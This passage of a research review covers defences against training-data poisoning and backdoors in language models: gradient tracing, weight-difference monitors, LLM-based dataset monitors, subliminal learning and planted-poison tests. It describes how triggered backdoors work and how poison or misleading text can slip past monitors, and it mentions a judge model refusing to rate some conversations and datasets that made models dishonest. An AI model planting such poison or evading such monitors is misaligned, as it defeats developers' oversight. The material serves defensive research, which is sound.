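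Reddy and colleagues used parameter gradients to link harmful answers to the training data behind them, with more success on one model than on another. They studied models that had been fine-tuned on code with security flaws and then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For each model, they compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUROC for separating insecure from secure examples was 0.865 for a version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. For a version of Qwen Coder it was 0.604, meaning that a random insecure example outranked a random secure one only 60% of the time. Text filters could hardly have made this connection, since the code and the harmful answers look nothing alike. The gradients of one model's answers did not always work for another model, so an investigator may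 need the affected model.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which kind of influence to trace. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly. The ranking of training samples changed when they measured the model's behaviour by its raw score for a category instead of its loss, and when they removed a sample completely instead of increasing its weight. Because the calculations were exact, these differences came from how they defined influence, not from approximation errors.

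For a backdoor, the usual measure is the loss on the whole bad answer. If a model answers a question correctly and then adds a link to a malicious site, tracing this loss to the training data credits every sample that taught the model to answer questions. Tracing the loss on the link alone is more likely to identify the poisoned samples. Li and colleagues similarly found that a measure matched to the behaviour can reveal samples that the default loss misses.

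### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

Tracing requires an example of the bad behaviour, and a backdoored model doesn't produce one until someone uses the trigger. A developer who monitors the finished model can try to catch that first use. In August 2025, *Watch the Weights* introduced a way to do this for a fine-tuned model without any of its training data. The method looks for what fine-tuning added to the weights, whereas auditors who repeat training steps check whether the declared data produced the weights.

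The developer needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. For two matrices in each layer, the method calculates the difference,

ΔW = W_after − W_before,

and finds the 20 directions in which that difference most strongly changes the layer's output. These are its top singular vectors. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, one or more of the directions should correspond to that reaction.

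As the model runs, the method then measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction at every token. This is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each direction, the method records the highest and lowest values seen so far in ordinary conversations. If the similarity to any direction falls outside its range in a new conversation, the method flags the conversation and widens the range. For example, if the similarity to one direction has always been between −0.1 and 0.1, the method will flag a conversation with a value of 0.6.

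The false positive rate falls as the method sees more conversations. The last of *n* similar conversations has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

2*t*/*n*.

For 1,280 directions, this limit drops below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

The researchers tested nine set-ups in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. LoRA, in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of additional weights.

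| How the backdoor was trained | Set-ups | Backdoor uses flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all the weights | 3 | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

In eight of the nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of backdoor uses with fewer than 1% false positives. It did worse in the ninth, where the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range had probably widened to include the model's reaction to them. A repeat with other trigger words gave a much better result.

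The result for poisoned feedback is useful because few other methods have been tested at that stage. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% of backdoor uses on the same five models. The weight-based method caught at least 98.7% on each model.

These rates measure how often the method catches someone using a backdoor, not how well it finds poisoned training data, which it never sees. It can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Because it widens the range after every alarm, it may miss a second use of the same trigger, so someone has to investigate the first. That investigation can start with tracing, since the flagged conversation supplies the bad output that tracing needs.

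The directions also don't reliably show what was in the data. The researchers examined OLMo 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose fine-tuning data is public. Requests for help with an image generator called Midjourney made up about 0.1% of that data and corresponded to three directions. Political content made up 2 to 4%, but the method found no direction corresponding to it.

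*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapted influence functions to the same task. The method needs the trained model and a small set of trusted examples. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss changes on each trusted example and on a new input, using the model's own answer to compute the new input's loss. The loss on the new input should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples if the model handles the input normally, and should follow them less closely if a backdoor produced the answer.

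The AUROC was at least 0.98 for several kinds of language-model backdoor, even when the model had been trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine activations. As with the weight-based method, an alarm identifies a suspicious conversation, and the developer must still find the training data responsible.

### Use in pretraining

None of these detection rates comes from a test on pretraining data. Perplexity filtering is the closest to being ready, because some developers already use it to clean web text. Researchers have also computed influence functions for large language models, but the work that Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite used them to study how such models reason, not to search for poison.

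The computation needed to analyse gradients is becoming less of an obstacle. At the speed Reddy and colleagues achieved, eight processors could compress the gradients of a billion examples of similar length in about 44 days. The developer would then need to know which behaviour to compare them with. GradSentry doesn't require this knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues say that its use in pretraining needs further investigation.

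Weight comparison is the hardest method to transfer to pretraining, which starts from random weights and so has no earlier model to subtract. *Watch the Weights* also tested its method on a model's weights directly, without a base model. It detected every backdoor use in some models and did little better than chance in others. A developer could subtract one pretraining checkpoint from the next, but the difference would include everything the model had learned in between, possibly from billions of tokens.

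## Language models as readers of training data

A developer can check the meaning of training samples by having a large language model (LLM) read them and rate how suspicious they are. Losses, gradients and activations reveal little about this meaning. The LLM monitor doesn't need a list of known triggers, and it can run before training starts.

### How an LLM monitor works

Lamerton and Roger used a very simple LLM monitor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the full text of one training conversation at a time and asked it to rate how concerning the conversation was as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning), with a brief reason. The short prompt did not mention loyalties, politicians or poisoning.

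The developer then chooses a threshold and flags every sample rated at or above it. To calibrate the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on similar data known to be clean and counts the false alarms.

A five-point scale allows only a few thresholds, and many samples will tie. If the developer can see the probability *p*ₖ that the model gives to each possible rating *k*, the average rating separates them:

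*s* = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

A sample with a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 scores 4.6, while one with a 99% probability of a 5 and a 1% probability of a 4 scores 4.99.

Finally, a person reads the flagged samples, starting with the monitor's reasons, and dismisses the false alarms.

Some models refuse to read dangerous text. Lamerton and Roger used a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge conversations with their trained models. Even after retries, Sonnet 4.5 gave no answer for 271 of 34,447 turns, and 83% of those failures were in conversations designed to activate the trained models' loyalty. Developers should therefore treat a missing rating as a warning sign.

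### Lamerton and Roger's results

Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of three training mixes. The clean conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned, with exact 95% confidence intervals for the precision. The last column gives the expected number of poisoned conversations in a random draw of 100, with the range that covers about 95% of draws.

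| Poison fraction | Poisoned among those rated 5 | Precision | Poisoned conversations expected in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 71% (29–96%) | 12.5 (6–19) |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 60% (15–95%) | 6.3 (2–11) |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 33% (1–91%) | 3.1 (0–7) |

The intervals are too wide for these counts alone to establish that precision fell as the poison became rarer, although the precision formula predicts that it should. Each draw contained two clean conversations rated 5, so the false positive rate hardly changed.

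These percentages measure precision, not recall. Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations each draw contained, so recall can only be estimated. Across the three draws, the monitor gave nine poisoned conversations a score of 5, and about 22 were expected to be present. That suggests a recall of about 41%, with a plausible range of 19% to 78%. The false positive rate was about 2.2%, with a plausible range of 0.8% to 4.7%.

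If these rates hold elsewhere, the monitor would be useful on a fine-tuning set of 50,000 samples of which 50 were poisoned. It would flag about 20 poisoned samples and 1,100 clean ones. Someone who read about 160 of the flagged samples, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned sample. At 500 tokens per sample, the reading would take about four hours.

Lamerton and Roger conclude that dataset monitoring identifies poisoned samples reliably and provides "a primary line of defence". Calling it a primary defence is reasonable, since their black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew who benefited. "Reliably" is too strong for nine detections and an estimated recall below half. The poison was also fairly easy to recognise, because it included conversations in which an assistant encouraged political violence. They warn that a more sophisticated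 attacker might evade dataset monitoring entirely.

In Furukawa and Oprea's tests on fine-tuning data contributed by users, an LLM judge did much worse on less obvious poison, finding almost none of the 100 poisoned examples.

### Reading a batch for themes

A monitor that reads samples one at a time can't detect that 200 of them recommend the same obscure product. A monitor can instead look for suspicious themes in a batch of samples, then check each sample against those themes.

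In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, in this way. It looked for themes in 1,000 samples, then removed every sample in the dataset that matched one. On a published backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger word, it found all the poison, with a false positive rate of 6.0%. On a clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the samples. A much cheaper filter, which looked for words unusually common compared with a reference dataset, also found all the poison in the backdoor dataset, with no false positives.

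The LLM was far more accurate when the prompt described the attack in full. With that description, it found every poisoned sample in two datasets designed to change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data, with false positive rates of 0.07% and zero. The word filter missed all the poison in one of them. A developer who has confirmed one poisoned sample could therefore describe it in the prompt and run the monitor again. But even a full description helped little against the harder poison that is the main subject of Draganov and colleagues' paper.

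Looking for themes in a small sample also fails when poison is rare. A random batch of 1,000 documents has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned document if 0.1% of the documents are poisoned, but only a 0.025% chance if 250 in a billion are. Even then, one poisoned document may not be enough to reveal a theme.

A developer can have a language model read every batch of training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied customers who upload fine-tuning data to remove a model's safeguards. One model read the whole dataset in batches of 100 and copied out suspicious examples, and another summarised the findings. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, then used the summary and other tools to give the entire fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

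The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs in which the agent's score identified the job as harmful, at three false positive rates.

| What the agent could use | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, and questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
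| The same, plus the summary of all batches | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All tools, including safety tests and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The summary helped most on a job in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. An agent that looked at a few examples usually missed the harmful ones. OpenAI's standard content filter flagged some examples in that dataset, but none that were harmful.

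These rates are for whole jobs, so they can't be compared directly with the recall of a monitor that rates samples. They are also rough. A 1% false positive rate means one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, and the researchers set the thresholds on the same audits they used to measure detection. Giving the agent more tools sometimes made the results worse by raising the scores of harmless jobs. The agent also gave high scores to a harmless dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

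In a single audit, an agent can fixate on a few examples. Egler and colleagues had another agent review ten audits and investigate further, using only training examples and questions to the models. This raised detection without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

Training data can also include text designed to mislead the monitor, such as a statement that the dataset is harmless. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent, but they warn that a skilled attacker might succeed.

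### What it costs

The cost depends mainly on the amount of text and the model's price. The following estimate assumes a small commercial model that costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. The instructions take 100 tokens and each answer takes 50. Fine-tuning samples average 500 tokens, and web documents average 1,680, the length of the poisoned documents in the 250-document study.

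| | 50,000 fine-tuning samples | One trillion tokens of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or documents | 50,000 | 595 million |
| Tokens read | 30 million | 1.06 trillion |
| Tokens written | 2.5 million | 30 billion |
| Total cost | $43 | $1.2 million |

The totals are proportional to the prices, so a model ten times as expensive would cost $430 and $12 million. For the fine-tuning set, either model costs far less than a person, who would need 1,250 hours to read it. Egler and colleagues' simpler audits, which looked only at selected examples, cost about $1 each, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average.

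For pretraining data, the monitor would process about 500 documents per dollar, compared with 22 million for the simple filters in Olmo 3's pipeline. But $1.2 million may still be small compared with the cost of training. By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. If the monitor has *M* parameters and the new model has *N*, one reading of the data therefore takes about

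*M* / (3*N*)

of the computation needed for training. For a monitor with 7 billion parameters and a new model with 70 billion, that is 3.3%.

Checking the flagged samples by hand costs much more. At a false positive rate of 2.2%, the fine-tuning set would produce 1,100 false alarms, which would take about 28 hours to read and cost $1,100 at $40 an hour. The trillion tokens would produce 13 million false alarms, which would take one person about 550 years to read and cost $44 million at the same hourly rate.

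A stronger model could check the flagged samples before a person does. It would read only about 2.2% of the data, so even at ten times the price it would add about 22% to the cost of the first reading. But it would miss some of the poison that the first model found. If each model had 90% recall and their errors were independent, both would flag only 81% of the poison for a person to check. The stronger model might also repeat many of the first one's false alarms, especially if the two had similar training.

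### Agreement between models and people

An LLM monitor can only flag errors it recognises. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* on 322 pieces of code and text from Poison Fountain, the service that sends deliberately flawed data to crawlers. They gave six language models the definitions and examples of defects that three human readers had used, then compared each model's answers with the majority answer among the readers.

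They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own number of "defective" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because people judged 68% of the documents defective, so a model that called every document defective would agree with them 68% of the time but have a kappa of 0. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people on 77% of documents and called 64.6% defective. Chance agreement would be 0.646 × 0.68 + 0.354 × 0.32 = 0.553, so its kappa is (0.77 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.48.

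The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and the share of documents that each model called defective.

| Model | Kappa | Accuracy | Implied recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.57 | 80% | 79% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.56 | 80% | 82% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.48 | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 74% | – | – |
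| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | 73% | 90% | 64% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.16 | 55% | 45% | 24% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled only 261 of the documents, too few to calculate comparable estimates. Agreement among the three people was 0.92, measured by Fleiss' kappa. This version of kappa is for more than two readers, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the models' scores, but the gap is large.

A false positive rate of 18% would make a monitor useless for finding rare poison. The rate might be lower on ordinary web pages, because even the documents people judged correct came from a poisoning service.

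Three of the models, including GPT-5.4-mini, estimated the overall defect rate about as well as people did, but they flagged different documents. A developer who compared only the overall rates would have thought these models could replace human readers.

The models matched the human labels more closely on nonexistent functions and false facts, which a reader can check one at a time. All six flagged broken logic and misuse of real functions less often than people did. One program wrote an empty value when data was present and tried to write the data when it was missing. Every line was valid, so a reader had to follow the logic of the whole passage to see the mistake.

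None of the six models was among the strongest available in November 2026, and stronger ones would probably do better. Models' reading ability has already improved in some respects. Egler and colleagues' agent learned a cipher from a few training examples and used it to question the fine-tuned model. They describe this as an advance on 2024 models. Before relying on a current model, a developer should therefore measure its error rates on their own data.

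Some errors are easier to find without an LLM's judgement. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that imported functions exist and that programs behave correctly. Testing the program that had reversed logic could have exposed the error immediately.

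## Poisoning that no single sample reveals

Set-level poison works through the combined effect of many samples, none of which looks suspicious alone. The number lists that taught a model to answer in German are an example. Each list contains almost no evidence of poisoning, so a perplexity filter, an LLM monitor and a human reader all struggle to flag it. A better monitor would have the same problem if it checked one list at a time, so the developer has to examine many samples at once.

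### How much evidence one sample holds

One toss provides almost no evidence of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 52.2% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, a fair coin gives about 5,000 heads and is rarely off by more than 100, while the unfair coin gives about 5,220. The KL divergence between the two coins is about 0.001 nats per toss.

The same calculation works for training samples. Let P be the probability distribution of poisoned samples and Q that of clean ones. The strongest evidence that a sample *x* can provide is its log-likelihood ratio,

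ln [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)],

which is positive when *x* is more likely to be poisoned than clean, other things being equal. Its average over poisoned samples is the KL divergence between P and Q. If that is 0.001 nats, one poisoned sample raises a 50% suspicion to about 50.025%. The ratios of independent samples add up, so 10,000 poisoned samples carry about 10 nats, or odds of 22,000 to 1.

Chance variation also adds up, but more slowly. The table shows how often a developer using the best possible test would misjudge a set that is either all clean or all poisoned.

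| Samples judged together | Average evidence | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 nats | 49% |
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 24% |
| 10,000 | 10 nats | 1.3% |

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits every detector that scores samples separately. If D is the divergence per sample, then

recall − false positive rate ≤ √(D/2).

For 0.001 nats, the rate at which a detector flags poisoned samples can exceed the rate at which it flags clean ones by at most 2.2 percentage points. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean samples can therefore flag at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

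### What a test on the whole set needs

To compute the log-likelihood ratio, a developer needs to know both distributions. Estimating Q requires a clean reference, meaning similar data known to contain no poison. The reference has to match the suspect data very closely, because harmless differences add up too. If slightly different topics in the reference contribute another 0.001 nats per sample, 10,000 clean samples will look as suspicious as 10,000 poisoned ones.

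P requires the developer to know what to look for. A developer who has a list of possible traits, and knows how each would change the data, can test them all. The chance that a clean set reaches *L* nats for at least one of *M* candidates is at most *M*e^(−*L*), so testing a million candidates instead of one takes about 14 more nats, or 14,000 more samples. Writing the list is much harder than testing it, because the trait may have no visible connection to the data.

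Real defenders often lack both. A company that buys fine-tuning data or crawls the web rarely has a second version of the data known to be free of the suspected influence.

Mixing in clean data makes the test even harder. If only a fraction ε of the set is poisoned, the evidence per sample shrinks to about ε² of its former value. With 10% poison, reaching 10 nats takes a million samples instead of 10,000, and with 1% it takes 100 million. If all the poison came from one supplier, records of origin let the developer test that supplier's data separately and avoid the dilution.

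### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a clear account of the design and repeat it:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
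2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and 100 answers to each.

The student often names cats, although it has seen only numbers.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its topic, moves a student with the same base towards the teacher's weights. In that paper's experiments, animal preferences also passed through lists of names, minerals and musical instruments, through written reasoning and through news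 summaries. The strength of the effect was unpredictable. For example, news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but none for giraffes.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' settings, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4% afterwards if the test began with the same standing instructions as the training data. The latter figure fell to 12.9% without instructions and 19.9% with instructions that called the model ChatGPT. A developer who tests with different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

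Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of the small additional set that LoRA trains. Clarke and colleagues saw a trait pass to a fully fine-tuned model, but in most of those runs it vanished as training continued. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to influence a fully fine-tuned model, though many companies use LoRA.

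Set-level poison doesn't always need a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues found that one such poison worked between unrelated models, and that filters flagged less than 6% of its samples, though the same filters caught every sample of an ordinary triggered poison.

### Broad behaviour from harmless examples

In subliminal learning, the data has no readable connection to the trait. In other cases the connection is visible, but only to someone who considers all the examples together. The bird-name experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), which used 208 obsolete names, is one such case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* gives the example of the American pipit, once called the brown titlark. A reviewer who saw "brown titlark" as an answer might think it quaint or slightly wrong, but not dangerous. Yet training on such answers together produced a nineteenth-century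 persona that would assert, for instance, that a woman's place is in the home. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open models than in GPT-4.1.

Reading many examples together helps, but even experts find it hard to predict what a dataset will teach. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 datasets whose side effects ranged from fairly obvious to surprising. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86%, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Even 86% is less useful in practice, because a developer who receives an unfamiliar dataset has no short list of behaviours to choose from.

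Such side effects can also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7, a released Anthropic model, more dishonest. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data could pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

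### Why testing batches separately can fail

A cautious developer might fine-tune a small model on each new batch of data and check the model's behaviour before adding the batch to the main collection. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues show how this check can fail. In the German experiment and three quite different ones, poisoned data had little effect on its own but a much larger effect after the researchers mixed it with clean data of the same kind. All figures in the table are for inputs that contain the trigger.

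| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 answers with obsolete bird names | nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test | misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 handwritten digits labelled "7" | other digits classified as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

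The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and the last is for a small image classifier. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers were misaligned under the same trigger, so testing the cheating examples alone would have revealed almost nothing.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the model still never answered in German when Clarke and colleagues trained it on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and returned to zero when all were poisoned.

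Clarke and colleagues turn their explanation, that clean data supplies a missing contrast, into a simple regression model. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c)].

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76 if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated (*q* = 0). With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays below 0.07 however much clean data there is.

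The formula reproduces the general pattern but not every result. Another open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. When poison was very rare, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor. Clean data can also weaken set-level poison that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which subliminal learning almost stopped once a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait.

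Statistical and behavioural tests need different data. A statistical comparison works best on one source at a time, because mixing sources dilutes the evidence. A behavioural test, which checks what a model learns from the data, has to include the other data that the model will train on. Even then, the test may miss the poisoning if no test prompt contains the trigger.

If the developer removed one batch at a time and retrained, as Baracaldo and colleagues did with sources, both batches would look poisoned here. The German answers would disappear whether the developer removed the poisoned lists or the clean ones.

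Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to zero every time. A developer would first have to find the identifying feature, and could not remove it if it were something essential, such as the subject of the data.

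These experiments used small models and mostly LoRA fine-tuning, so they don't show whether clean data has the same effect in pretraining or in larger models.

### Tracking which model wrote the data

If a trait can pass through any text that a model writes, a filter should check which model wrote the text as well as what it contains. A developer who records which model generated each dataset can refuse data from a model they haven't examined, or regenerate it using a model with a different base from the one being trained. The subliminal learning experiments support both rules, but none of them tested a tracking system, so its detection rate is unknown. Using a different base would not have stopped the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied.

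Records of the writer make another test possible. Egan and colleagues developed a method called STIFLE for a developer who suspects that a model carries an unwanted trait but doesn't know which. The suspected model generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. For dataset *j*, the weight change is Δⱼ. The trait should appear in every Δⱼ to about the same extent, while the skills vary from task to task. The method estimates the trait's direction as

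*û* = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary most.

Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

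Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a model fine-tuned on a tenth task. Removing that direction from the weight change eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer could therefore identify the trait without having to guess it.

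The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested only simple preferences and left backdoors to future work. A backdoor might be harder to reveal this way, because it may not affect every dataset equally.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing weights can detect the use of a backdoor, and related methods can suggest what a model has learned from data that nobody has read. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying an inherited trait from the fine-tuned weights alone, by comparing the change in weights with directions that represent words in the base model.

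*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations instead of weights. It runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. A developer can convert each average into the words it most resembles, or add it to the model's activations and read what the model then writes. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number lists, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

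The researchers gave these results to an automated investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Compared with an investigator that could only talk to the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, this worked because each model had trained on one narrow subject. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. A company's main training run mixes many subjects, so a small poisoned part might leave no readable trace. A developer could make the trace clearer by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each batch, but in experiments like those of Clarke and colleagues, the copy may not learn the trait.

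### Describing a dataset through a model's internal features

A developer can also use a model's activations to predict what a dataset will teach it before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations that a dataset produces and added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target before fine-tuning, how often it was predicted to do so after fine-tuning, and how often it did so after fine-tuning on data that never mentioned the target.

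| Target | Before | Predicted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction had the right direction for three of the four targets, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and it was completely wrong for New York. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found any sign of the four targets. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, or a little more.

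These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best multiple for each prediction from a range of values. A developer also has to know which questions to ask. Wang and colleagues used datasets made up entirely of biased samples and expect mixtures with normal data to be harder.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a method that doesn't require a guess about the behaviour. It examines preference data, in which every example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features, lists the features present in each answer. Many of these correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusals or religious texts. The method groups similar features and similar examples, then calculates

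Δ = (average of *u* inside a group of examples) − (average of *u* outside it),

where *u* measures how much more often the features occur in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Because Δ averages over many pairs, it can reveal a preference too weak to notice in any single pair. The rejected answers also partly make up for the lack of a clean reference.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measured which features became more or less common in its answers. Predictions for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (an R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. Some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

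The method showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model scored worse on safety tests after training. It also predicted that the model would flatter users who proposed speculative physics theories. These flaws were accidental, but in a separate experiment Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as constant talk of goblins in 5% of the data. They did this to test ways of suppressing a known trait, so they report no recall or false positive rate for unknown poison. Number lists might be especially hard for this method because the features they activate may have no readable connection to the trait.

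## Testing the monitoring with planted poison

Most published detection rates come from researchers who planted poison in a public dataset and counted how much of it their detector found. Developers can do the same with a copy of their own data to learn which kinds of poison their monitoring catches and at which points of entry.

### Running a test

A small group outside the monitoring team should run the test:

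1. Copy part of the data and the pipeline onto separate machines.
2. Choose several kinds of poison and several points of entry.
3. Run the monitoring on the clean copy and count the false alarms.
4. Plant known samples without telling the monitoring team when, where or how many.
5. Record what each stage does to each planted sample.
6. Train small models to confirm that the poison works.
7. Destroy the copy and everything made from it.

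Developers can easily overlook a point of entry. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That failure concerned misuse, but poison can also enter through contractors' feedback. Planted samples should enter as early as an attacker's would, because a test that adds web text after curation can't measure what curation removes.

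The monitoring team shouldn't know how many poisoned samples were planted. Furukawa and Oprea set their anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples because about 2% of the mixture was poisoned, but a real defender would not know that percentage.

The log should record whether each planted sample survived and in what form. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories in AI agents, uses four labels that also suit a training pipeline: exact, transformed, fragmented and not observed. For example, a sample is fragmented if a rewriting model deletes its trigger but keeps the harmful answer. The log should also name the rule that removed a sample. If that rule is a length limit, an attacker could get past it by changing the document's length.

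A filter that deletes a lot of data will catch some poison by chance, so Draganov and colleagues included a control that removed 10% of the samples at random. A filter that removes the same share of the data has to catch well over 10% of the planted samples to be worth using.

### Confirming that the poison works

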